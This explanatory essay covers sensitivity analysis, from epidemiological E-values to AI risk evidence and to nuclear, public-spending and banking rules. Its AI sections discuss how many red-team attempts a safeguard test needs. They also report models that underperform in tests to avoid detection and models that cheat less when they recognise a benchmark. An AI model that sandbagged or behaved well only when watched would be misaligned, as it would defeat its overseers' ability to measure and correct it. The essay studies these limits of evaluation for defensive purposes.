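Much medical evidence comes from observing people rather than from randomised trials. If people who take a drug fall ill more often, the drug may be the cause, or they may have been less healthy to begin with. Epidemiologists call such a hidden difference unmeasured confounding. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value, which measures how strong the confounding would have to be to explain the whole result.

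The calculation starts with the risk ratio, RR, which is the risk among people who took the drug divided by the risk among those who did not. Suppose a hidden factor is up to a times as common in one group as in the other, and raises the risk of illness by up to b times. It can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

ab ÷ (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the answer when a and b are equal and this expression equals the observed ratio. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

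E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 1.24, E is 1.24 + √(1.24 × 0.24), or about 1.79. To account for the whole association, a hidden factor would have to be 1.79 times as common among people who took the drug and also multiply the risk of illness by 1.79. If either link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

Researchers still use the E-value widely. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) reports an E-value of 1.40 for a link between air pollution and deaths with a risk ratio of 1.089.

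Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, object that the E-value adds no information, since it is only the risk ratio on another scale. The formula uses the risk ratio estimated from the data, but no information about which confounders exist or how strong they are. Readers have to supply that knowledge, and many authors apparently do not. A review by Blum and colleagues found 516 E-values in 87 papers. The median was 1.82 where the authors thought confounding unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it likely, so the more confident authors had, if anything, slightly less room for error.

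Reece and Hulse (2023), in *Geospatiotemporal and Causal Inferential Study of European Epidemiological Patterns*, linked cannabis use to birth defects and wrote that E-values above 1.25 usually imply causality. A risk ratio of just 1.04 gives an E-value of 1.25, so by that standard almost any association would count as causal.

In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) reply that the inventors of the E-value never set a cut-off for a large value, because what counts as large depends on the subject and on which confounders a study has already measured. They want researchers to name the likely confounders, compare the E-value with the known strength of similar factors, and report a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. Their best argument is that 52 of 69 comparable papers without E-values did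 not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

Judging what is plausible can be difficult even with good data. Sjölander and Greenland (2022) showed this in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, using records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. They looked at whether patients who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to have a later psychiatric diagnosis. The risk ratio was 1.24 before adjustment and 1.15 after adjustment for 14 other factors. They then treated the 14 factors as unmeasured and assumed there were no others.

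The E-value for the unadjusted result was 1.79, and the combined confounders far exceeded it. The most extreme combinations differed in frequency between the two groups by a factor of at least 9.9, and the risk of a diagnosis differed 261-fold between the best and worst combinations. The confounders were therefore much stronger than someone who took 1.79 as a comfortable margin would have expected. They still could not explain the whole result, because the extreme combinations were so rare that the actual bias was only 7%.

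Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, estimates the probability that confounding is strong enough to explain away an observed association. The method starts from an assumed distribution for the strength of confounding, because the data can't separate confounding from a real effect. With a moderate assumption, the probability is about 0.4% for an E-value of 4.25 and about 50% for E-values between 1.32 and 1.39.

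These probabilities are probably too low. Costa measures confounding by how much it multiplies the true risk ratio, so a factor equal to the observed ratio is enough to explain the result. The calculation instead uses the E-value, which is always larger than the observed ratio when there is an association. An E-value of 4.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 2.4, and Costa's starting assumption alone gives an 8% chance of confounding that strong.

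### Applying this to AI evidence

Bias-adjustment thresholds can extend switching values from the inputs of an AI risk model to the studies behind those inputs. In the invented example, uplift is 0.005, and its switching value is 0.025 when the other inputs are at their central values. Suppose the 0.005 is a weighted average of two results: 0.004 from a trial, with 80% of the weight, and 0.009 from an expert survey, with 20%. The average would have to rise by 0.020 to reach the switching value.

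| Source | Estimate | Correction needed | True value at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 0.004 | 0.020 ÷ 0.8 = 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Survey | 0.009 | 0.020 ÷ 0.2 = 0.100 | 0.109 |

The reviewer should check the trial before the survey unless the survey's error could be four times as large, even though a rating system might mark the survey as the weaker evidence. If both sources underestimated uplift by the same amount, an error of 0.020 in each would be enough to move the risk estimate across the tolerance line.

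Two features of the medical method don't carry over. In a network like the one for social anxiety, dozens of other comparisons dilute an error in any one trial. An input to an AI risk model may depend on a single study, in which case the study's threshold is the input's switching value. The model also multiplies its inputs together, so a study's threshold changes whenever the estimate of another input changes. If the number of capable actors doubled to 40, the switching value for uplift would fall to 0.0125, and a correction of only about 0.009 to the trial's result would reach it.

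Medical reviewers also have research that measures how far the results of well-run and badly run trials differ. Caldwell and colleagues used it to argue that a bias of 0.5 on the log odds scale was larger than researchers had seen for objective outcomes such as hip fractures. Without similar research on AI studies, a reviewer can't make that kind of argument.

*Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) applies the E-value outside medicine, to research on software. For AI risk, the E-value would suit studies that compare attackers who chose to use an AI model with attackers who did not. It is less necessary in randomised trials, because chance decides who gets the model.

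For AI safety claims, the E-value would usually have to be applied in reverse. A medical researcher typically wants to know whether confounding could have created an effect, whereas a reviewer of a safety claim needs to know whether it could have hidden one. Suppose attackers who use a model succeed 1.2 times as often as those who don't, and the risk would reach the tolerance line at 2.4 times. Confounding would have to hide a factor of 2, for which the E-value formula gives 2 + √2, or about 3.4.

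The value of 3.4 is well above the medians in Blum and colleagues' review, but it may not be high enough to be safe. A difference in expertise could mask that much danger if experts were 3.4 times as common among people who didn't use the model as among those who did, and 3.4 times as likely to succeed as everyone else. Experts may well need a model's help less, and expertise could easily make an attacker that much more likely to succeed.

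## Whether tests and trials of AI models can rule out a switching value

A bias-adjustment threshold measures how biased a study's result would have to be to change a decision. Even an unbiased study may be too small to rule out the switching value. Suppose a trial estimates uplift at 0.005, but its results are consistent with anything up to 0.05. The estimate is below the switching value of 0.025, but the trial gives a reviewer little reason to believe that the true uplift is.

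### How many attempts a safeguard test needs

In the invented example, the developer's median estimate is that 2% of attempts get past the safeguards. The switching value is 10% if the other inputs stay at their medians, and 2.4% if the tolerance line applies to the mean risk.

Suppose testers make 46 independent attempts and one gets through. If the true success rate were 10%, one or none would get through less than 5% of the time, so the test rules out a 10% rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

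| Rate to rule out | Test result | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none gets through | 29 |
| 10% | one gets through | 46 |
| 10% | two get through | 61 |
| 2.4% | none gets through | 124 |
| 2.4% | 2% get through | about 4,100 |

The last row requires 4,100 attempts because 2% and 2.4% are hard to tell apart. (A common approximation gives about 3,300, which is lower than the exact figure.) Even with 4,100 attempts, a developer whose true rate was 2% would have only about an even chance of passing, because luck could easily push the measured rate slightly above 2%. An 80% chance of passing would take about 8,500 attempts. Using the row with 124 attempts instead would not help, since safeguards that let 2% of attempts through would block all 124 only 8% of the time.

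A rule based on the mean is less demanding than this, because it doesn't require 95% confidence, only that the reviewer's average estimate of the failure rate is below 2.4%. Before any testing, the range given earlier for the safeguards has a mean of 4.1%. Updating that range on 46 attempts with one success lowers the mean to about 2.3%, and the model narrowly passes. With two successes, the mean would be about 3.7% and the model would fail. The small test is therefore enough for the mean rule if the result is good, but the verdict then depends partly on the reviewer's starting range.

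### Which attempts count

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines both assumptions for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful.

Attempts are not independent if testers write many of them from one template, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by

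1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of attempts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 46 attempts would be worth about 24 independent ones, and the developer would need nearly 90 to rule out 10%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate.

The developer also has to decide what counts as an attempt. In the invented example, the 2% is the chance that an actor who tries to use the model eventually gets past the safeguards, possibly after many prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 gets through, someone who sends 100 unrelated prompts has a 9.5% chance of success, almost the switching value of 10%. Real attackers also learn from each refusal. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign of prompts as one attempt and requires a different tester or a fresh start for the next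 one.

Published results often leave it unclear whether a rate is per prompt or per response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, reported four harmful results in 328 test prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%, which would rule out a switching value of 10% but not one of 2.4%. Users would experience the rate per response, but this can't be calculated from the card, because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and the card did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

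Unrepresentative testing is harder to fix, because more attempts can't reveal a weakness that testers never probe. If 2% of tested attacks succeed, and some real attackers use an untested method that always works, the overall success rate reaches 2.4% when 0.4% of attackers use that method and 10% when about 8% do.

Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The attack prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Nearly all the real queries came from ordinary users, so this doesn't show that the tests miss real attacks. Checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

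### What a clean result proves

Developers often report that a test found no harmful output at all. Kaur derives how long a clean run must be from two judgments: how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one, and how likely the model seemed to be unsafe before the test. If L is the ratio of the two losses and O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, then

τ = 1 ÷ (L × O).

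Here τ is the largest fraction of the original odds that the model is unsafe that may remain after the result. If a regulator starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than a delay, τ is 0.01, so the clean run must be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. The table assumes that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one.

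| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The eight test sets that Kaur reviewed contain between 250 and 2,100 items. The largest could meet this standard for harms that occur once in 100 trials, but none comes close to meeting it for rarer harms. Still, a clean run of only 520 independent prompts rules out harm rates above 0.57%, which is more than enough to rule out a switching value of 2.4%.

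The number of clean trials needed depends heavily on the prior odds. A regulator who started out 90% sure that the model was acceptable would need 478 clean trials instead of 915. Two people who disagree about a developer's record could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same test was long enough.

Kaur's figures also understate how many trials most developers would need, because a model that is only just acceptable would rarely have a clean run, meaning one with no harmful outputs. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 200, a model with that rate has about a 1% chance of a clean run in 915 trials. Under the same decision rule, its developer would typically need about 3,000 trials and would normally see about 15 harmful outputs. If only clean runs were accepted, nearly all such developers would be rejected, or they would have an incentive to run shorter tests.

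Better attacks can sharply reduce the numbers. Suppose an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Each time such a campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, so three independent failures are enough to meet the regulator's standard. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones is much less informative, even though it succeeds just as often against unsafe models. Developers can measure how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models by running it on a model they know is unsafe. Kaur found that almost none report the result.

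### Uplift trials

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public one in a physical laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

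Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with effects ranging from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The invented risk model uses the difference between the rates, not their ratio. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −9 to +6 points. That interval includes an uplift of zero, which is all that "no significant difference" means here. It also includes the developer's estimate of 0.005 (0.5 points) and the switching value of 0.025 (2.5 points). If three more people in the AI group had finished, the measured uplift would have been 0.025.

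The trial was too small partly because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial with a similar completion rate would need about 860 people per group to have a 50% chance of ruling out an uplift of 0.025 when the true uplift is 0.005, and about 2,000 per group to have an 80% chance.

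Progress on individual steps was less reassuring than the main result, with the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, this implies an uplift of 0.021, just below the switching value, and the top of the range implies about 0.09.

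But to cause a catastrophe, someone who completed these tasks would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and take further steps, none of which the trial tested. Suppose AI helps only with the tested tasks. If someone who completed them had less than about a 40% chance of managing everything else, even a 6-point increase in completion would add less than 0.025 to the chance of a catastrophe. With the pooled analysis, the chance of managing everything else would have to be below about 28%. So the trial might rule out the switching value, but only when combined with a separate estimate of that chance.

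The participants used models from mid-2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. Developers have since released several stronger generations, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk from the most advanced models. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. More practised users might have got more help from the same models.

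### Expert estimates

Some inputs, such as the number of people who will attempt an attack, can't be tested before release, so developers have to ask experts. In the method that Murray and colleagues developed at the risk management organisation SaferAI, the researchers first choose the most relevant test of AI ability for each input. Experts then separately give a best guess and a range, discuss their reasons and answer again. A simulation combines their answers, with each run taking all its inputs from one expert, chosen at random. An expert who is pessimistic about everything therefore produces runs in which every input is high. This preserves some of the correlation between inputs that simpler calculations ignore, but it can't correct an error that all the experts share.

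The nine security experts who estimated the inputs to the ransomware model disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. One expert estimated an input with AI at a third of the value the researchers had given for that input without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

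Experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. If they had all taken disagreement seriously, they would have given wider ranges the further their estimates were from the group's average. Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two for each expert and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. A narrow range from an expert with a correlation of 0.08 is weak evidence that the true value is inside it.

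Murray and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. Expert review can evidently catch some bad numbers, although this check involved only one reviewer.

The published figures for the ransomware model are detailed enough to calculate switching values. Without AI, the most likely values are 10 groups of attackers, 200 attempts each per year, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying them gives about $102 million a year. Murray and colleagues set no tolerance line, so suppose a regulator set one at $500 million.

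| Input | Most likely value | Published range | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 1 to 40 | 49 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | 977 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | separate ranges for each step | 31% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.35 million to $1.9 million | $3.9 million |

The ranges for attackers and attempts run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the range for damage is the sum of the ranges for ransom payments and recovery costs. Each range excludes the switching value for its input. Many steps within an attack have no switching value. For example, an attacker who has broken in has a 65% chance of spreading through the victim's network, so even certain success would raise the total by only about half, which is too little to cross the tolerance line.

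But the damage could still cross the $500 million line if both inputs changed together. With 25 groups making 400 attempts each, it would be $512 million, and both numbers are well inside their ranges. In a version where attackers used the best AI of October 2025, and language models made the estimates instead of human experts, the simulated total ran from $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th. That range includes the $500 million line. The total may also be too low, because the language models' estimates of quantities were up to 70% below those of the human experts.

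### Hidden abilities and models that recognise tests

A larger sample doesn't help if a test consistently makes a model look safer than it is. One cause is under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out everything a model can do. They may give it poor tools or instructions, or it may refuse to answer or deliberately hold back. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes adversarial tests in which OpenAI's model sometimes avoided detection by underperforming.

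Refusals are easy to allow for, because testers can count them. OpenAI counts them as successes when it tests dangerous abilities, according to a passage of its GPT-6 Astra system card quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. This gives a cautious upper bound on what the model could do. Suppose a model solves 60 of 200 problems and refuses 40, and the developer's limit is 90. If the model could have solved all 40, its total would be 100, which is over the limit. The refusals would change the decision only if the model could have solved at least 30 of them. The developer could investigate that by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

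Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Suppose a model never misbehaves in the share of tests where it notices that it is being tested, and that its behaviour in the rest is typical of real use. Then

real failure rate = measured failure rate ÷ (1 − share of tests it notices).

If the measured rate is 2%, the real rate reaches 10% when the model notices 80% of tests, and 2.4% when it notices 17%.

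There is some evidence on that share for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's finding that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the share were 43%, a measured failure rate of 2% would imply a real rate of 3.5%, which is over the stricter switching value but well below the other. This is only an illustration, because a model that notices a test may change its behaviour in ways unrelated to safety. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about the direction or size of the effect.

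A direct experiment found a larger bias. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%, almost a fivefold drop. A bias of that size in the invented developer's tests would be nearly enough to hide a failure rate of 10%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

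Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. A reviewer who assumed that tests make models look safer would have corrected these results in the wrong direction.

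Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its performance in opposite directions. This may help explain the large effect on Fable 5.2, since the line peralice added mentioned behaviour as well as testing. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also argues that different beliefs about a test affect behaviour differently, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that only one of 15 correlations between its measures of test awareness was significant. A single correction for all models and tests would therefore be unreliable.

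Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout. It would then produce a clean result at least 10% of the time, no matter how many attempts the testers made, so a clean result could reduce the odds of danger by at most a factor of ten. The regulator in Kaur's example needed a factor of 100, which these tests could never provide.

Outside evaluators have already encountered this limit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. In September 2026, the news site Transformer reported that the evaluator Apollo Research had similarly said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions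 that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model reliable across settings.

Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is a better remedy than running more tests. It measures the tests' bias, which a reviewer can compare with the fivefold or 1.2-fold bias that would change the decision. But developers can do this only after a model is in use, and only for failures common enough to measure.

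## Rules in nuclear safety, public spending and banking that ask what would change a decision

Nuclear regulators, finance ministries and bank supervisors also have to judge estimates that nobody can fully test in advance. Each field has rules that require the organisation seeking approval to look for the point at which the decision would change.

### Guideline figures for nuclear plants

The owner of an American nuclear plant can use a risk model of the plant to support a request to change something its licence depends on, such as how often it tests certain valves. The model estimates how often accidents would seriously damage the reactor's fuel (core damage) and how often they would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could get to safety (a large early release).

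The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the US nuclear regulator's guide to such requests, sets figures for how much risk a change may add.

| Added frequency of core damage, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
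| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

For large early releases, every figure is ten times lower. The plant's operator compares its mean estimates with these figures, but the NRC calls the lines between the bands "intentionally blurry" and reviews a request more intensively the closer its estimates are to a line. The lines are firm only where an operator may approve its own changes, and in those cases a result above the figure does not meet the guideline.

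Besides calculating the mean, the plant's operator must identify the alternative assumptions that would push the result towards being unacceptable, then either test them or explain why they don't apply. The NRC limits this to reasonable alternatives, meaning those that the technical community broadly accepts and that are at least as well founded as the operator's own assumption. This keeps the work manageable, but a danger that few engineers believe in can escape testing. The same rule would work badly for AI, because few assumptions about AI risk are broadly accepted and a developer could use the rule to exclude almost any assumption it didn't like.

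### Three kinds of nuclear uncertainty

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how plants should carry out this search and how NRC staff should check it.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in the model, such as how often a pump fails to start. The plant's analysts give each number a probability distribution and run all of them through the model to get a mean. When several components share one failure estimate, an error in it affects all of them, so the analysts must vary those components together or show that doing so makes no difference. Otherwise the mean can come out too low, as it did in the earlier example of an attacker who must get past the same safeguards twice.

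Model uncertainty is doubt about how the plant would behave, where experts use different approaches and none is clearly right. For instance, perhaps nobody has calculated whether some equipment would keep running if its room lost cooling. A cautious analyst assumes it would always fail, and can then rerun the model assuming it doesn't need cooling.

If the doubt concerns a single failure, the analyst first applies the "risk achievement worth" test described earlier for drones, which assumes that the failure is certain. In Drouin and colleagues' example, a plant has an estimated core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year and a limit of 5 in 100,000, so its margin ratio is about 1.7. The analyst can set aside any failure that, if certain, would multiply the estimate by less than 1.7.

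If certain failure would take the total over the maximum, the analyst looks for the "transitional" probability at which the total reaches it. This is a switching value under another name. The total rises in a straight line with the probability of any one failure, so

p* = p + (1 − p) × (m − 1) ÷ (A − 1),

where p is the present probability, m is the margin ratio, and A is the factor by which certain failure would multiply the total. Suppose p is 0.01 and certain failure would triple the total. The transitional probability is then about 0.34. (For the invented developer's safeguards, p is 0.02, m is 5 and A is 50, and the formula gives the familiar 0.10.) The plant must then ask whether any credible account of the equipment would put its failure probability as high as 0.34. If one would, the uncertainty is "key" to the decision, and the plant has to justify the change in spite of it.

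One doubtful assumption often affects the probabilities of several failures. The analyst then has to set all of those probabilities to 1 together and rerun the model, because adding the separate results doesn't give the combined effect. Suppose a plant loses cooling only if two pumps both fail, each with a probability of 0.01. The loss becomes 100 times as likely if one pump is certain to fail, and 10,000 times as likely if both are.

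Drouin and colleagues also want analysts to group uncertainties that affect the same function. After a power cut, for example, operators can repair the plant's diesel generators or wait for the grid to recover. Many generators need battery power to start, and the batteries last longer if operators switch off unneeded equipment. Errors about the grid, the repairs, the batteries and the operators could therefore together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Structural engineers solve this problem by calculating a design point. Nuclear analysts choose the groups by judgement, so they can miss a combination.

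Analysts often test an assumption by multiplying a number by 2, 5 or 10. Drouin and colleagues accept this only if the analyst can justify the factor from an understanding of the problem, or sets up monitoring to check it after the change. An AI developer who doubled every input and reported that the risk stayed under the line would likewise have to explain why they chose a factor of two.

Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the model leaves out. If the plant's operator knows about an omission, it can calculate the worst credible outcome and show that this would add negligible risk. The argument has to be more convincing when the modelled risk is already close to the guideline.

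That doesn't work for dangers nobody has recognised. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) gives the example of the Davis-Besse plant, where boric acid severely corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. At some plants with known leaks, engineers had greatly underestimated the corrosion rate because they had misjudged the leak or the conditions around it. For such dangers, the NRC relies on safety margins, several independent layers of protection, and monitoring.

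### What happens close to the line

NRC staff decide how much justification to demand by comparing the plant's mean result with the guideline.

| Mean result | Audit of the plant's risk model | Other scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| At least about ten times below the guideline | Generally none | Staff look for relevant criticisms in earlier peer reviews of the model |
| Within a factor of ten, but not close | Unlikely | Staff check how the plant resolved those criticisms |
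| Slightly below or slightly above | Likely, limited to the main issues | Staff expect measures that compensate for the added risk |
| Clearly above | In depth | Staff typically refuse, unless the change lowers the plant's overall risk |

However far the mean is from the guideline, staff also check that the plant's monitoring would detect deterioration in good time. Once the mean challenges the guideline, they treat every relevant model uncertainty as key.

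The NRC compares means, and the invented AI developer's mean is 1.7 times the line, which puts it in the third or fourth row. Its median, with a margin ratio of 5, appears to put it in the second row, so a developer who reported only the median would get a much lighter review than it should.

One weakness of the scheme is that staff treat a request as belonging in the second row if its mean falls there, even when the 95th percentile reaches the third. Two plants with the same mean could therefore get the same review even if one plant's risk estimate was far less precise.

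### The South Texas application

The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, used this system to settle a long-running safety problem. If a large pipe bursts inside a reactor building, the escaping water and steam can tear insulation off nearby pipes, and the debris can clog the strainers that protect the emergency cooling pumps. The plant had already fitted much larger strainers, and its operator argued that removing the insulation would expose workers to radiation for too little gain in safety.

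The plant's engineers found that the cooling system could take up to 191.78 pounds (about 87 kilograms) of fine fibre. They then modelled breaks of every size at the pipe welds, assumed that any break producing more fibre than this would damage the core, and added up the expected frequency of such breaks. This limit and worst-case assumption replaced an uncertain input, so they no longer needed to estimate the chance that a given amount of debris would stop the pumps.

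According to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), the added risk fell in the NRC's lowest band, and the method simplified the review. The NRC approved the request in July 2017. It also exempted the plant from parts of its emergency cooling rules (NRC, *STP Nuclear Operating Company; South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2*, 2017).

The engineers still had to estimate how often pipes break, and NRC staff questioned those figures during the review. The plant's answers included a paper on whether to combine expert estimates with an arithmetic or a geometric mean. If two experts say 1 in a million and a third says 100 in a million, the arithmetic mean is 34 in a million, while the geometric mean is less than 5 in a million. An AI developer who pools expert estimates of uplift has to make the same choice, which could easily determine whether the result crosses the tolerance line.

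In 2026, the NRC proposed letting plants use numerical limits to assess which changes they may make without its prior approval. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2026) gives the limit for the added chance of core damage as 5 in 10 million a year, half the upper bound of the lowest band in the existing guide. The committee broadly supported the proposal but noted questions about the quality of the plants' risk models and how they assess uncertainty. A stricter limit gives some protection when no reviewer checks a change first, but it doesn't show whether the plant's risk model is faulty.

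### Switching values in British spending plans

UK government departments use the Green Book to assess new regulations as well as spending. HM Treasury requires them to calculate switching values for at least their preferred option and to present these with the other results.

Besides the point where the net benefit reaches zero, it suggests looking for the value at which a different shortlisted option becomes more attractive, which can be much closer. If Option Willow had faced a rival worth £0.50 million, its investment cost could have risen by only about £80,000 before the rival became the better option, compared with £582,000 before its net benefit reached zero. A decision about an AI model may also have more than two options, such as full release, release to vetted users and no release. A reviewer who compares only full release with no release could miss the value at which release to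 vetted users becomes the better option.

Departments can also use switching values for benefits that have no market price. Suppose a museum costs £2 million a year more than its measurable benefits and has 100,000 visits a year. Its unmeasured benefits would have to be worth at least £20 a visit to cover the gap. The department must then use past evidence to explain whether that is likely.

HM Treasury tells officials not to reject a proposal simply because its ratio of benefits to costs is below a fixed figure. A proposal with a ratio below 1 can still be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can price. Like the NRC's blurry lines, this leaves room for judgement. It also makes it easy for a department whose switching value is uncomfortably close to its estimate to argue that the unpriced benefits make up the difference.

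### American rules whose benefits nobody can count

US agencies assess the costs and benefits of major regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, but President Trump ordered it reinstated in January 2025. Under the 2003 version, agencies should do a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when important benefits can't be quantified, to find the switching value of those benefits.

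Agencies often need to calculate a break-even point for security rules, because nobody knows how many attacks a rule will prevent. In 2011, the Department of Homeland Security proposed registering people who buy and sell ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. It calculated that the rule would cover its costs if it prevented one attack of that size about every 14 years.

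How hard that is to meet depends on how often such attacks would happen without the rule. If there would be one every seven years, the rule would have to stop half of them. If there would be one every 50 years, the rule would not be worth its cost even if it stopped them all.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, has defended the method. He argues that when an agency can't quantify a rule's benefits, a break-even figure at least shows the public what the agency would have to believe for the rule to be justified. He thinks the method works best when the agency knows an upper or lower limit for the benefit, or can compare it with something people have already valued.

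Critics object that break-even analysis can justify almost any rule, because an agency can nearly always call the required benefit plausible. An agency can also reduce the number of attacks a rule must prevent by assuming each one would do more damage. If each attack did ten times as much damage, the ammonium nitrate rule would need to prevent only one every 140 years.

The method can also count against spending. In 2011, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied it to the increase in US homeland security spending since the attacks of September 2001. They found that, to break even, the extra money would have to stop more than four attacks a day on the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010. A break-even figure is informative when it is far outside what anyone could believe, as this one is, and much less informative when it falls in the range where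 nobody knows the true value.

### Banks that start from their own failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes it has failed and works back to the events that could have caused the failure, rather than imagining a recession and calculating its losses, as it would in an ordinary stress test.

Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, requires banks to identify circumstances that would make their business plan unviable and to assess how likely these are. This is called reverse stress testing, and the European Banking Authority's 2018 guidelines also call for it. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high compared with the risk the bank has said it will take, the Prudential Regulation Authority requires the bank to prevent or reduce it. A bank can fail well before it has used up its capital, because depositors and lenders may leave as soon as they lose confidence.

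Many scenarios can ruin the same bank. A bank that can survive losses of up to £10 billion could reach that limit through property loans alone, or half through property loans and half through a cyberattack. The most informative scenario is the most likely one that reaches £10 billion, which is the bank's equivalent of a design point. But banks usually choose scenarios by discussion, so managers who want the bank to look safe can pick a catastrophe too unlikely to worry anyone.

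Supervisors can make this harder by setting the end point themselves. In December 2025, the European Central Bank announced a test in which 110 banks would each describe geopolitical events that could lower their main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. Because every bank has the same end point, a supervisor can see which banks needed an implausible story to reach it and ask why.

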